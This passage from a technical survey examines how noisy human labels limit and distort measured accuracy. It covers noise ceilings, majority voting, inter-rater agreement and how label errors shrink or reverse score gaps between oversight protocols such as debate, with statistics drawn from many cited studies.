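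An experimenter who knows something about how the errors overlap can narrow the bounds. Obradović formalises an assumption he calls the "tendency to wrongly agree": where the reference is wrong, the new test is more likely than not to make the same error. This is plausible for two tests that use the same kind of swab. For the judge who scored 82%, it would mean that r is at least one half, so true accuracy would lie between 67% and 82%. If the errors were instead independent, true accuracy would be about 96%. An experimenter would therefore need evidence about which mistakes the judge and raters share before claiming that noisy labels had caused the judge's accuracy to be underestimated.

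### Scores above the ceiling

If a judge's errors are independent of the raters' errors, the judge's expected score is at most q. If a judge scores above q by more than chance would explain, either the judge repeated some of the raters' mistakes or the labels were more accurate than the experimenter thought.

If the estimate of q is right, a judge who scores above q must also have made some errors. With q at 85%, 15 of every 100 labels are wrong. A judge who scores 90% must have matched at least 5 of those wrong labels, so the judge's true accuracy is at most 95%. Each further point in the score lowers this maximum by one point, and a judge who matches every label is right on exactly 85% of the questions.

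Chen, Ye and colleagues give a small example of how this can happen. A classifier learns to sort eight points into two groups from labels that are wrong a quarter of the time. When each point has one label, the best-fitting classifier memorises the labels, so it matches all of them but is right on only 75% of the points. With 32 labels, each point has several, and some contradict each other. The best-fitting classifier then matches 75% of the labels and is right on every point. A model judge that had seen the answer key during training could also get a high score by memorising the labels, including the wrong ones.

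Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, follows a fixed rule for such scores. If a classifier makes significantly fewer errors than the estimated minimum, he treats this as a warning rather than as proof that the classifier is superhuman. He then checks whether the ceiling was set too low, test labels leaked into training, or the ceiling and the score were calculated for different kinds of label. He also splits each item's raters into two groups, one for estimating the ceiling and one for scoring the classifier, so that the same raters' mistakes do not affect both.

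The ceiling was hard to estimate because each text in Inoshita's main dataset had only about three raters, who chose among 27 emotions and "neutral". Three raters can agree by chance, which makes a text look less ambiguous than it is. Estimates of the unavoidable share of one classifier's errors ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the statistical correction used for this. A share above 100% is impossible and would have triggered his alarm, even though only the estimation method had changed. Inoshita claimed only that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

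Santhoshkumar (2026), in *TamilEOT*, uses the accuracy of the reference labels as the ceiling on measured accuracy. One person listened to 197 clips of Tamil telephone calls and judged whether the speaker had finished talking. Santhoshkumar then picked a language model that closely matched those judgements and used it to label the whole collection. The labels appeared to be 97.1% accurate, and the paper notes that a score much above this would mean agreeing with the labelling model's errors. But the estimate depends on one listener, who turned out to be wrong about three clips, and a sample of 197 clips leaves a margin of roughly two points either way. The best model tested scored 86.1%, far enough below the ceiling that this uncertainty doesn't matter, though it would have made a score of 98% hard to interpret.

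### How a majority vote raises the ceiling

Experimenters can raise the ceiling on measured accuracy by having several people label each question and using the majority answer. With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right (probability q³) or exactly two are (probability 3q²(1 − q)), so the total probability that it is right is 3q² − 2q³. For q = 0.85, this is 93.9%, so a perfect judge would score 93.9%, and the judges in the running example would score 79.9% and 74.6%.

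For any odd number of raters m, the accuracy of the majority is

Σ C(m, j) qʲ(1 − q)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (m + 1)/2 to m

where j is the number of raters who are right and C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose them. Five raters give 97.3%.

These figures assume that raters err independently and that every question is equally hard. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that if questions differ in difficulty and raters still do better than chance on each one, the formula can only overstate the majority's accuracy. In the extreme case where every rater is right on the same 85% of questions and wrong on the other 15%, a panel of any size gives the same labels as one person, and the ceiling stays at 85%.

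If some questions mislead most people, a very large panel can be less accurate than a single rater. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 45% of the time on the rest, so a single rater averages 85%. A majority of three is right on 87.9% of all questions and a majority of five on 88.0%. As the panel grows further, its accuracy falls towards 80%, because the majority becomes almost certain to be right on the ordinary questions and wrong on the misleading ones.

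Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the shortfall with language models in place of human raters. Nine models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. If the models had made errors independently at the same rates, their majority answer would have been right on about 94% of the pairs. It was right on 72.0%, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

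Kohli converts this dependence into an effective number of votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. With φ at 0.39, nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise this above 2.6. The effective number measures how much independent information the votes contain, but it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right, because that also depends on whether the errors are concentrated on the same few questions.

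Taking a majority vote also gained little with more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked three leading models from different companies to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models matched the reference label on 92% of pairs on average, and their majority matched it on 93.3%. The majority would have reached about 98% if the models' errors had been independent, but the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.56.

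Hossain and colleagues take this as evidence that the models share mistakes, but errors in the reference labels would produce much the same pattern. Whenever all three models judged a mislabeled pair correctly, the experimenter would record a shared mistake. Suppose that the models erred independently and were each right on 97% of the pairs, while 5% of the labels were wrong. Each model would then score about 92%, their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.59, and their majority vote would score about 95%. The researchers checked the effect of label errors by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they ran that check on five weaker models, each prompted in two ways, with an average accuracy of about 63%, so the models' own errors far outnumbered the flipped labels.

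### Graded scores

When judges give scores on a scale instead of choosing an answer, experimenters often report the correlation between the judge's scores and the raters' average scores. Charles Spearman, a psychologist, showed in 1904 that noise in a measurement weakens its correlation with anything else, an effect called attenuation. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, apply his formula to noisy human ratings:

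observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

The true correlation is the correlation between the judge's scores and average ratings free of rater noise. Reliability is the share of the variation in the observed averages that comes from real differences between items. Rater noise adds variation that the judge's scores can't predict, so the observed correlation is smaller than the true one.

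A perfect judge has a true correlation of 1, so the ceiling is the square root of the reliability. Reliability is also the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of the same size. Its square root is larger, so a judge can correlate with a panel more strongly than a second panel would. The same holds for questions with two possible answers if the answers are equally common and coded as 0 and 1. In the running example, two raters then correlate at 0.49, while a perfect judge correlates with either of them at 0.7.

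Parkinson and colleagues built a classifier that uses street photographs to estimate how safe a place feels to pedestrians. To test it, they collected 3,669 ratings of 494 photographs on a five-point scale. Two people rating the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average.

To estimate reliability, the researchers randomly divided each photograph's raters into two halves and correlated the two sets of averages. They repeated this 2,000 times and found a mean correlation of 0.356. That is the reliability of half a panel, and the Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the reliability of a whole one. If r is the reliability of a panel, a panel k times as large has a reliability of

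kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Doubling the half panel gives a reliability of 2 × 0.356 / 1.356 = 0.525. The ceiling is the square root of this, 0.725, but the researchers report 0.737. The classifier's correlation with the average ratings was 0.262, which they give as 35% of their ceiling. It is 36% of the corrected ceiling.

Rater noise therefore explains little of the classifier's poor result. The researchers estimate that even with noise-free averages, the correlation would rise only to 0.355. They tested a second version that had done 44% better on a benchmark, but its correlation on the same photographs was only 0.250. They suggest that some outside constraint limited both versions. Disagreement among raters can't be that constraint, since both versions' correlations were only about a third of the maximum it allowed.

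More ratings per photograph would raise this ceiling, which Parkinson and colleagues estimate at 0.366 for one rating, 0.780 for ten and 0.870 for twenty. These figures are approximate because the formula assumes the same number of ratings for every photograph, but 16 photographs had about 64 each and most of the others had about five. Spearman's formula also assumes that rater noise is unrelated to the classifier's errors. The ceiling applies only to agreement with the population the raters came from.

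### Upper and lower noise ceilings

Neuroscientists often estimate a noise ceiling as a range. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili et al., 2014) describes a method for comparing models of the brain with recordings from several people. For each person, researchers record how differently a brain region responds to the two images in each pair. They score a model by how well its predicted differences correlate with each person's. Even the true model would score below 1, because the recordings are noisy and people differ.

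Researchers estimate the upper bound by correlating each person's data with the average of everyone's, including that person's own. This overstates the true model's score because the average contains some of the same noise as the person's data. They estimate the lower bound by leaving that person out of the average. This understates the true model's score because an average of a few people is still noisy.

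The same method works for raters. Suppose five people score a set of essays, and any two people's scores correlate at 0.49. If their noise is independent, a perfect judge's scores would correlate with each rater's at 0.70. The lower and upper bounds on that correlation would be about 0.62 and 0.77. With twenty raters, they would narrow to about 0.68 and 0.72.

Nili and colleagues recommend looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and for better data if it reaches a ceiling that is far below 1. A model that reaches the ceiling may still be wrong, but researchers cannot reject it without more data, as *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains.

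Both bounds count anything the raters share as part of the truth, as the split-half method does. If the raters share a preference for longer answers, as the MT-Bench voters may have, both bounds rise. A judge with the same preference could then reach the ceiling, while one who marked only for quality would fall short.

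## Simulations: a judge can agree with raters more than they agree with each other

Researchers in language technology have long treated agreement between raters as the highest score a model can reach. They reason that if people agree with each other on only 75% of items, nobody should expect a program to agree with them more often.

Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) made an early version of the claim in *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*. Their programs selected which meaning of a word a text used, such as whether "crane" meant a bird or a machine. They took agreement between human judges as the upper bound on performance because they thought unreliable judgments limited their ability to measure it. They noticed that this bound depended heavily on the instructions. An earlier study had found 68% agreement, while theirs found 96.8%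 under quite different conditions.

Later writers often dropped the reference to measurement. *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) quotes six papers on the subject, one of which describes average agreement as "upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of the claim and also hired a professional literature search service, but none of the papers that made it cited a source.

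They did find six papers describing 20 systems that scored above the raters' agreement. The raters' median agreement was 0.75, and the systems' median score was 0.836. One program detected lies in recordings of real trials, a task on which the raters' kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20.

Most of the six papers report the models' performance as F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's "yes" answers that the rater also labelled "yes") and recall (the share of the rater's "yes" items that the model found). Comparing F1 with kappa is fair only when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when raters mark phrases in a long text. In other tasks, the comparison favours the model.

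Boguslav and Cohen argue that the 20 results are not noise, because the scores and agreement in those results correlated at 0.81. This is weak evidence, because keeping only the pairs in which one number exceeds the other makes even unrelated numbers correlate, at about 0.5 if both are spread evenly over the same range.

Researchers still treat the agreement between raters as a ceiling on a model's agreement with them, which can make a weak model look better than it is. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) says a classifier "reached fair agreement against that ceiling". The ceiling was a kappa of 0.506 between three raters, and the classifier's kappa against their majority label was between 0.20 and 0.40, depending on the task. If the raters made independent errors and the labels were balanced, a perfect classifier would have reached about 0.89.

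### Why the best answer beats a second rater

Suppose a share v of raters would answer "yes" to a question. A judge who always gives the more popular answer matches a randomly chosen rater with probability max(v, 1 − v). Two randomly chosen raters match with probability v² + (1 − v)². If v is 0.8, the judge matches a rater 80% of the time, while two raters match only 68%.

The judge never does worse than the second rater in this comparison. The second rater sometimes gives the popular answer and sometimes the unpopular one, so their chance of a match is a weighted average of v and 1 − v, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. The results are equal only if raters are unanimous or evenly split. The gap is widest when v is 0.75, at 12.5 percentage points.

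This is why a perfect judge in the running example agrees with raters 85% of the time, while raters agree with each other only 74.5% of the time. The algebra also holds when the popular answer is false. If 80% of raters share a false belief, a judge who repeats it matches them 80% of the time, and one who knows the truth matches them 20% of the time.

### Two simulated raters and a trained model

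Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the claim with simulated raters. Each item was a number x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A rater answered "yes" with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This is 50% when x is 0, 73% when x is 1 and 88% when x is 2. Both raters used the same formula but made their random choices separately.

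Both raters labelled the same 100 test items, and each also labelled a separate set of 500 training items. Richie and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to the 1,000 training labels. They then compared the model's more probable answer for each test item with each rater's label. They repeated the procedure 100 times.

| | Model and a rater | The two raters |
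|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Average kappa | about 0.35 | 0.16 |

The algebra predicts almost exactly this result. Averaged over the distribution of x, the more popular answer matches a rater 67.5% of the time and two raters match each other 58.7% of the time, giving kappas of 0.35 and 0.17. The model had learned which answer was more popular and gave it every time. Richie and colleagues concede that the result may seem obvious.

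Across the 100 simulation runs, the model's F1 tended to be higher when the raters' F1 was higher, with a correlation of 0.48. Low agreement between raters therefore predicts a low score for the model but does not cap it. This correlation may explain why so many people believed that agreement between raters sets a cap.

### Raters with different habits, models with less information

In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues made the raters more realistic and the model less capable. They varied four things:

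- **Rater bias.** They shifted one rater towards "yes" and the other equally far towards "no". At the largest shift, an item that had been a coin flip for both got a "yes" from one rater 62% of the time and from the other 38% of the time.
- **Consistency.** At the lowest setting, raters chose as in the first experiment. At the highest, an unbiased rater who would have answered "yes" to an item 62% of the time did so 95% of the time.
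- **Missing information.** The raters also responded to a second number that the model never saw, with a weight of 0, 0.25 or 0.5 relative to the first.
- **Model noise.** In half of the settings, the model chose its answers at random according to its estimated probabilities instead of always giving the more probable one.

The first three factors had three levels each and the last had two, giving 54 settings, each run 400 times. The raters had a higher average F1 than the model in eight settings. The model lacked information in all eight and was also noisy in seven. In the one where it was not noisy, the raters were unbiased and highly consistent, and the hidden number had its largest weight.

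Rater bias increased the model's advantage. Suppose that one rater would answer "yes" to an item 90% of the time and another 70% of the time. They would agree with each other 66% of the time, slightly less often than two raters who would each answer "yes" 80% of the time. A judge who answers "yes" would still agree with them 80% of the time on average. The model learned a compromise between the two raters, so it was closer to each of them than they were to each other.

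Richie and colleagues highlight a setting they consider realistic, in which the raters had a kappa of 0.61 and slightly different biases, and the model lacked some information. The model still agreed with the raters more than they agreed with each other. Across all the settings, the model exceeded the raters' agreement in 46 of 54, but this is not an estimate of how often real models would, because the researchers chose the weights on the hidden number so that both outcomes would occur. At least one of the 46 should be a tie, because a noisy model with full information, compared with unbiased raters at the lowest consistency, is in effect a third rater.

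### When guessing looks like skill

A model can also exceed rater agreement without being accurate. When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question, any third answer matches exactly one of them. If they disagree on every question in a set, their agreement is zero, but a coin flip matches each rater half the time on average.

In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) simulated pairs of human labels and added a labeller that chose at random. When many items were disputed, the random labels could appear to correlate with the human labels better than the human labels did with each other. As the share of undisputed items grew, the random labeller's correlation with the human labels fell far below the correlation between the human labels. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items with different levels of human agreement.

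Merging categories can also hide differences. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a model never used two of the five labels. Its kappa with a human rater was 0.76 after the researchers merged the labels into two groups, while two human raters had a kappa of 0.68.

### The highest score a dataset can support

Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, used simulation to estimate the highest believable score on a dataset of 343 web pages. Raters had placed the pages on a four-level scale, from clearly non-controversial to very controversial. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen controversial page above a randomly chosen non-controversial one.

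Foley paired several ways of simulating a system's answers with several ways of deriving the truth from the labels, and ran each of six pairings 10,000 times. In the most favorable pairing, the system copied one randomly chosen rater's label for each page, the truth was the average of that page's labels, and the median AUC was 0.890. When the truth was also a single randomly chosen label, the median fell to 0.852. In the least favorable pairing, Foley corrupted the true labels at a rate based on the raters' overall agreement of 64.3%, and the median was 0.639.

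The best published classifier had an AUC of 0.856. Foley concluded that it had exhausted the dataset and that nobody should believe a higher score without more labels. That conclusion is too strong, because the simulated systems imitate individual raters, and a classifier that predicts the typical judgment can do better than an individual rater. In the most generous pairing, 95% of the simulated scores were above 0.862, slightly higher than the published classifier's score. However, that pairing inflates the simulated scores, because the copied label is also part of the average that counts as true.

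Foley's method translates agreement into whatever score a researcher plans to report, which a kappa can't do. But the result ranges from 0.639 to 0.890, depending on how the raters are assumed to behave.

### Bounds on accuracy from agreement alone

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) ask when agreement data can show that a model is more accurate than the average rater, even if nobody knows the true answers. Their method compares an upper bound on the raters' accuracy with a lower bound on the model's.

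For the upper bound, they assume that a rater is at least as likely to be right when another rater is right. Two equally accurate raters are then both right with probability at least q². They agree whenever both are right, so their agreement is also at least q², and therefore

q ≤ √(average agreement between raters)

In the running example, the bound is √0.745, or 86.3%, only slightly above the true 85%. If raters share mistakes, their agreement rises and the bound becomes looser, but it still holds. When raters differ in accuracy, the bound is strictly valid only if the average also includes each rater's perfect agreement with themselves. Xu and colleagues calculate the bound with and without this self-agreement.

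The model's accuracy is at least M, its measured accuracy against the raters' combined label. This assumes that where the combined label is wrong, the model gives the right answer at least as often as any particular wrong one. On two-way questions, this means the model repeats no more than half of the wrong labels. If M is higher than the upper bound on the raters' accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average rater.

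A judge in the running example who was right 95% of the time would score 89.5% against the majority label of three raters, enough to pass the test. Against one rater's labels, the same judge would score only 81.5%. If errors are independent, no judge could pass against a single rater's labels, since even a perfect one would score 85%.

Xu and colleagues checked the method on 100 images of coloured objects and 100 images of shapes. Ten raters named the most common colour or shape in each image. The researchers knew the correct answers because they had generated the images. The average rater was right on 83.6% of the colour images and 54.2% of the shape images. The bounds held for both tasks. The stronger of two models passed the test once there were more than four raters for colours and more than six for shapes.

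The assumptions also held. On the shapes images whose majority label was wrong, the stronger model was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. These percentages are consistent with only 19 images, so the evidence for the weaker model is thin.

Xu and colleagues then applied the test to published results on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that five raters had each labeled as implication, contradiction or neither. The average rater's accuracy was at most 87.9%, or 90.4% by the stricter calculation. The best model scored 91.9%, and they report 99.99% confidence that it was more accurate than the average rater. On a test of whether film reviews were positive or negative, the best model also scored above both bounds, but the confidence was only 62% because the test was smaller and the margin narrower.

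These confidence figures account for the limited number of items but not for the chance that an assumption is false. The models that classified images had learned from generated examples, so they could not have picked up the raters' mistakes. The language models had trained on human labels from the same collections as the test items. They could have learned the raters' habits, as the neural network did in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, and then repeated more than half of the wrong labels. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions against some true labels where possible, but they could not do this for the language tasks.

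### What simulated raters leave out

In Richie and colleagues' simulations, no item has a true answer apart from what the raters tend to say, so the model's success shows only that it can predict raters. The simulated raters also choose at random on each item, independently of each other. If real raters shared errors, they would agree with each other more, which would reduce the model's advantage.

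Newer simulations include more of these complications. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which examines a method for deciding whether a model can replace a human rater, gives each simulated rater its own tendency towards certain wrong labels. In another version, half of all errors on an item are the same tempting wrong answer. The paper also varies how many items each rater labels and includes cases where agreement is barely above chance.

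In a more elaborate simulation, someone still has to decide how strong each bias is. Agreement data often can't be used to work out those strengths, because different kinds of error can produce the same split between raters.

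## Theory: how label errors hide differences between oversight protocols

An experimenter who compares two protocols usually cares more about the gap between their scores than about either score. Errors in the answer key don't cancel out of this gap, even though both judges are scored against the same key. In the running example, labels from a single rater lower protocol A's score by 10.2 points (from 84% to 73.8%) but protocol B's by only 8.4 (from 78% to 69.6%), so A's true lead of 6 points appears as 4.2.

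### The gap shrinks by a factor of 2q − 1

On two-way questions with independent errors, measured accuracy is (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p. Subtracting one protocol's score from the other's removes the first term and leaves

measured gap = (2q − 1) × true gap

Dorner and Hardt derive the same result by counting only the questions on which the two judges give different answers. Where the judges agree, both match the label or neither does, so the gap doesn't change. If the judges in the example err independently of each other, A's judge alone is right on 18.48% of questions and B's judge alone on 12.48%. With a perfect key, the difference is the true gap of 6 points. With q at 85%, some labels credit the wrong judge, so A's judge alone gets credit on 17.58% of questions and B's judge alone on 13.38%. Each of these wrong labels takes credit from one judge and gives it to the other, so it counts twice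 in the gap, and the factor is 2q − 1 rather than q.

If raters err independently and both answers are equally common, kappa between two raters is (2q − 1)². The shrinking factor is then the square root of kappa, as in Spearman's correction for correlations. At a kappa of 0.49, every gap shrinks to 70% of its size, and at a kappa of 0.25, it shrinks to half.

Kappa gives the wrong factor if the raters share mistakes. The two raters who were misled by the same ten questions had a kappa of 0.8, although q was only 85%. An experimenter relying on that kappa would expect a 6-point gap to appear as 5.4 points, but it would appear as 4.2 if the judges' errors were unrelated to the raters'. Kappa between individual raters also understates how much of the gap will appear when the key uses majority labels. With three raters per question, the gap in the running example appears as 5.3 points, and with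 five it appears as 5.7.

Shrinkage also distorts comparisons between subjects. Suppose debate's true accuracy is 6 points higher than consultancy's on both programming questions and questions about essays, but 97% of the programming labels are right and only 70% of the essay labels are. The measured gaps would be 5.6 and 2.4 points. A reader could easily conclude that debate helps less with essays, although label errors cause the whole difference between the two gaps.

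### How many questions an experiment needs

A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. The usual standard for planning an experiment is 80% power at the 5% level, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the gap is real, using a test that would find a gap 5% of the time if there were none. When both judges answer the same questions, the number of questions needed is about

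n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

where g is the gap that the experimenter expects to measure and d is the share of questions on which the judges differ. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. In the running example d is 0.31, and the formula gives these figures:

| Kappa between raters | Label accuracy | Measured gap | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 6.0 points | 670 |
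| 0.8 | 94.7% | 5.4 points | 840 |
| 0.6 | 88.7% | 4.6 points | 1,120 |
| 0.49 | 85% | 4.2 points | 1,370 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 3.0 points | 2,690 |

The number of questions needed is almost exactly proportional to 1/kappa. An experimenter who plans for perfect labels and gets labels with a kappa of 0.49 therefore needs about twice as many questions as planned. With 200 questions, the chance of a significant result falls from about one in three to less than one in five.

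These figures are for judges whose errors are unrelated. Judges often find the same questions hard, so they differ less often and the experiment can be smaller. If A's judge were right and B's wrong on 10% of questions, and the reverse on 4%, about 300 questions would be enough with perfect labels. With q at 85%, the number would still roughly double, to about 615.

Giving each protocol its own set of questions takes more questions than necessary when labels are noisy. With perfect labels and unrelated errors, each protocol would need the same 670 questions as before. With q at 85%, each would need about 1,800, because one set can contain more wrong labels than the other by chance. When both judges answer the same questions, they are scored against the same wrong labels, which removes this source of chance variation.

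Adding questions restores the statistical power lost to label errors, but the measured gap remains too small. With 100,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval in the running example would run from about 3.9 to 4.5 points, well below the true gap of 6. A team that would pay for protocol A only if it gained at least 5 points would wrongly reject it, and a larger experiment would make them more confident in that decision.

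### How label errors reverse a ranking

So far the labels have been equally accurate on every question, so errors could shrink the gap but never change its sign. Dorner and Hardt also work out what happens when label accuracy depends on which judge is right. Let b be the share of questions that only the better protocol's judge gets right and w the share that only the worse protocol's judge gets right. Let q_b and q_w be the accuracy of the labels on those two groups. Then

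measured gap = (2q_b − 1)b − (2q_w − 1)w

Suppose that A's judge alone is right on 16 of every 100 questions and B's judge alone on 10. A is still better by 6 points. But the labels are only 65% accurate on the first group, compared with 85% on the second:

| Who is right | Questions | Points to A | Points to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's judge | 16 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| Only B's judge | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
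| Total | 26 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

The better protocol now appears to be worse by 2.2 points. Adding questions makes the estimate of this false gap more precise, so the experiment becomes more likely to favor the wrong protocol. With about 4,200 questions, it would have an 80% chance of finding B, the worse protocol, significantly better.

Overall agreement between raters would not reveal this. If labels were right on about 89% of the remaining 74 questions, label accuracy across the full set would still average 85%. Two raters who erred independently on each question would agree on about 76% of the full set, slightly more than the 74.5% they reach when every question is equally hard.

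If the labels are 85% accurate on questions where only B's judge is right (q_w), the ranking reverses once their accuracy on questions where only A's judge is right (q_b) falls below about 72%. A smaller drop in q_b is enough when the true lead is smaller compared with the number of questions on which the judges differ. Errors can also exaggerate a lead. If q_b were 95% and q_w were 65%, the 6-point lead would appear as 11.4 points.

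### Which questions the better protocol gets right

The order is preserved if q_b is at least as high as q_w. Dorner and Hardt assume this and describe exceptions as unusual. Their example is a worse classifier that trained on part of the test set and learned its wrong labels.

They expect the better classifier to keep more of its measured lead when label errors are concentrated on difficult questions. Suppose one classifier gets only the hardest tenth of the questions wrong, and another guesses. The guesser can beat the better classifier only on the hardest tenth, where labels are least reliable. If labels were 90% accurate on the easier questions and 60% accurate on the hardest, the true gap of 40 points would appear as 35. The same number of label errors spread evenly across all questions would shrink it to about 30.

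This reasoning assumes that the better judge and the raters find the same questions hard. That may be false in an oversight experiment, because a protocol such as debate is meant to help a judge with questions that people get wrong on their own. Suppose that the raters worked without help and that B's judge, who got little help, thinks much as they do. The raters then probably did badly on the questions that only A's judge gets right, since B's judge got them wrong, and well on the questions that only B's judge gets right. This would make q_b lower than q_w, and scoring against the key would penalise A for the improvement that A was designed to produce.

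The argument is much weaker if the raters knew something that neither judge did. A question can be easy for raters who have read a whole story but hard for judges who have seen only quotations from it.

Label accuracy falls on contested items in at least one dataset, a collection of Tamil telephone speech unrelated to oversight. Santhoshkumar estimated that its labels were 99.3% accurate on clips where the two sources of evidence recorded for each clip agreed, and 93.5% accurate on the 38% of clips where they conflicted. A fall of that size would cut A's lead on the 16 and 10 questions above from 6 points to about 4.1. If A's judge alone were instead right on 13% of questions and B's judge alone on 12%, the same fall would turn A's 1-point lead into a half-point deficit. The sample was small, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the direction is what one would expect.

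It is therefore mathematically possible for label errors to reverse the ranking of two protocols in an oversight experiment. This is most plausible when the protocols are close in accuracy and the raters worked unaided. Showing that it had happened would require much better labels for the questions on which the two judges differ.

### One label on more questions, or several on fewer

An experimenter who can afford a fixed number of labels can collect one label per question for many questions, or several per question for fewer questions and take the majority. Dorner and Hardt prove that collecting one label per question is the better way to identify the better of two classifiers when each question has two possible answers.

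In the running example, 1,500 labels could cover 1,500 questions once, 500 questions three times or 300 questions five times. Protocol A would fail to come out ahead in about 0.2% of experiments with the first design, 1.8% with the second and 4.2% with the third.

The strength of a comparison between protocols depends on the number of questions multiplied by the square of the shrinking factor, the factor by which label errors reduce the measured difference. Going from one label per question to three raises the factor from 0.70 to about 0.88. This multiplies the product by 1.57, whereas using the extra labels on new questions would triple it. For any label accuracy q, taking the majority of three labels multiplies the factor by 1 + 2q(1 − q). This is at most 1.5, so the product grows at most 2.25 times, which is still less than the gain from labelling three times as many questions. The same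 is true of larger panels, because they always multiply the factor by less than the square root of the number of raters.

That argument uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an upper bound on the chance of choosing the wrong classifier. A bound can be looser for one design than for another, so comparing bounds does not settle which design is better. The full proof relies on Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the chance of error shrinks as the test grows. For a test of n questions, that chance is at most

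(2√(xy) + z)ⁿ

where x is the probability that a question gives a point to the better classifier alone, y the probability that it gives one to the worse classifier alone, and z the probability that it separates neither. In the running example, three questions with one label each multiply this bound by about 0.9914. One question with three labels multiplies it by only 0.9955.

The same bound shows how many more questions are enough when an experiment compares several protocols. With one label per question, about 1,050 questions guarantee a 95% chance that A beats a single rival that is 6 points worse. About 1,810 questions, less than twice as many, guarantee the same chance that A beats nine such rivals at once.

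The theorem is proved only for sufficiently large tests. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that it holds for tests of any size, and they found no credible exception in nearly five billion combinations of test size, label accuracy and classifier accuracy. The theorem also assumes that raters do better than chance on each question and that label errors don't favour the worse classifier.

If errors favour the worse classifier, extra labels can correct the comparison by making q_b and q_w more alike. In the example of a reversed ranking, A still trails by 1.8 points with a majority of three and by about 0.2 with a majority of seven, but leads by 0.6 with nine raters per question. This works only if raters are right more often than not on the hard questions. If most people get them wrong, a larger panel makes the reversal worse. Even where label errors favour the worse classifier, single labels were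 the better choice in two thirds of the combinations that Dorner and Hardt tried, although both designs can still pick the wrong winner.

They name two more exceptions. Several labels per question can be worthwhile if the experimenter wants to know a classifier's exact accuracy, since single labels leave the score further from the truth, or if the questions themselves are expensive. The theorem doesn't cover questions with more than two answers or adaptive schemes, such as asking a third rater only when the first two disagree. In the running example, this adaptive scheme produces the same final labels as a full panel of three but uses an average of 2.26 labels per question. A comparison with 80% power would then take about 1,960 labels, still more than the 1,370 needed with single labels.

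### When each question costs a debate

The exception for expensive questions matters in oversight research. A new question for a classifier may cost almost nothing apart from its label. In an oversight experiment, each new question needs a debate under one protocol and perhaps a consultancy under the other, and a judge has to read each transcript and reach a verdict. If the judges are people, their time can easily cost more than the label.

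Suppose that running both protocols on a question costs $50 and a label costs $5. These are the costs of reaching 80% power in the running example:

| Labels per question | Questions | Labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,370 | 1,370 | $75,350 |
| 3 | 867 | 2,601 | $56,355 |
| 5 | 746 | 3,730 | $55,950 |
| 7 | 702 | 4,914 | $59,670 |

Collecting three labels per question requires almost twice as many labels in total as collecting one, but it costs a quarter less overall. Collecting five is very slightly cheaper than three. Three labels are cheaper than one when running the protocols on a question costs more than about two and a half times as much as a label. With model debaters and model judges, a question may cost a few cents and an expert label many dollars, in which case one label is cheaper and the original advice holds. Extra labels also save less if raters share mistakes.

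### Evidence from professional translators

Real ratings support the advice to label more items, at least in machine translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied how to rank translation systems. Professional translators marked each translation error and its severity, and a formula turned the marks into a score. Three translators rated every output of 15 English–German systems and 13 English–Chinese systems on 181 documents, which gave nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages.

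The researchers then drew subsets of these ratings to simulate smaller studies. They measured how often a repeated study confirmed the first one, meaning that every significant difference in the first study had the same direction in the second. Studies with one rating per item were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings per item on half as many documents. Differences between documents evidently added more noise than differences between raters.

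Some translators were also harsher than others, so a system could lose simply because a harsh one rated it. Having the same translator rate every system's version of a document roughly doubled stability for English–German. In oversight experiments where people directly grade the quality of each protocol's result, the same precaution would keep differences in rater harshness from being mistaken for differences between protocols.

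A stable ranking can still be wrong, as Riley and colleagues acknowledge. If label errors reverse the ranking, repetitions of a large enough experiment would consistently find the same wrong winner. The translators were also experienced, and the study could not test large panels because it had only three ratings per item.

### When the target is a spread of opinion

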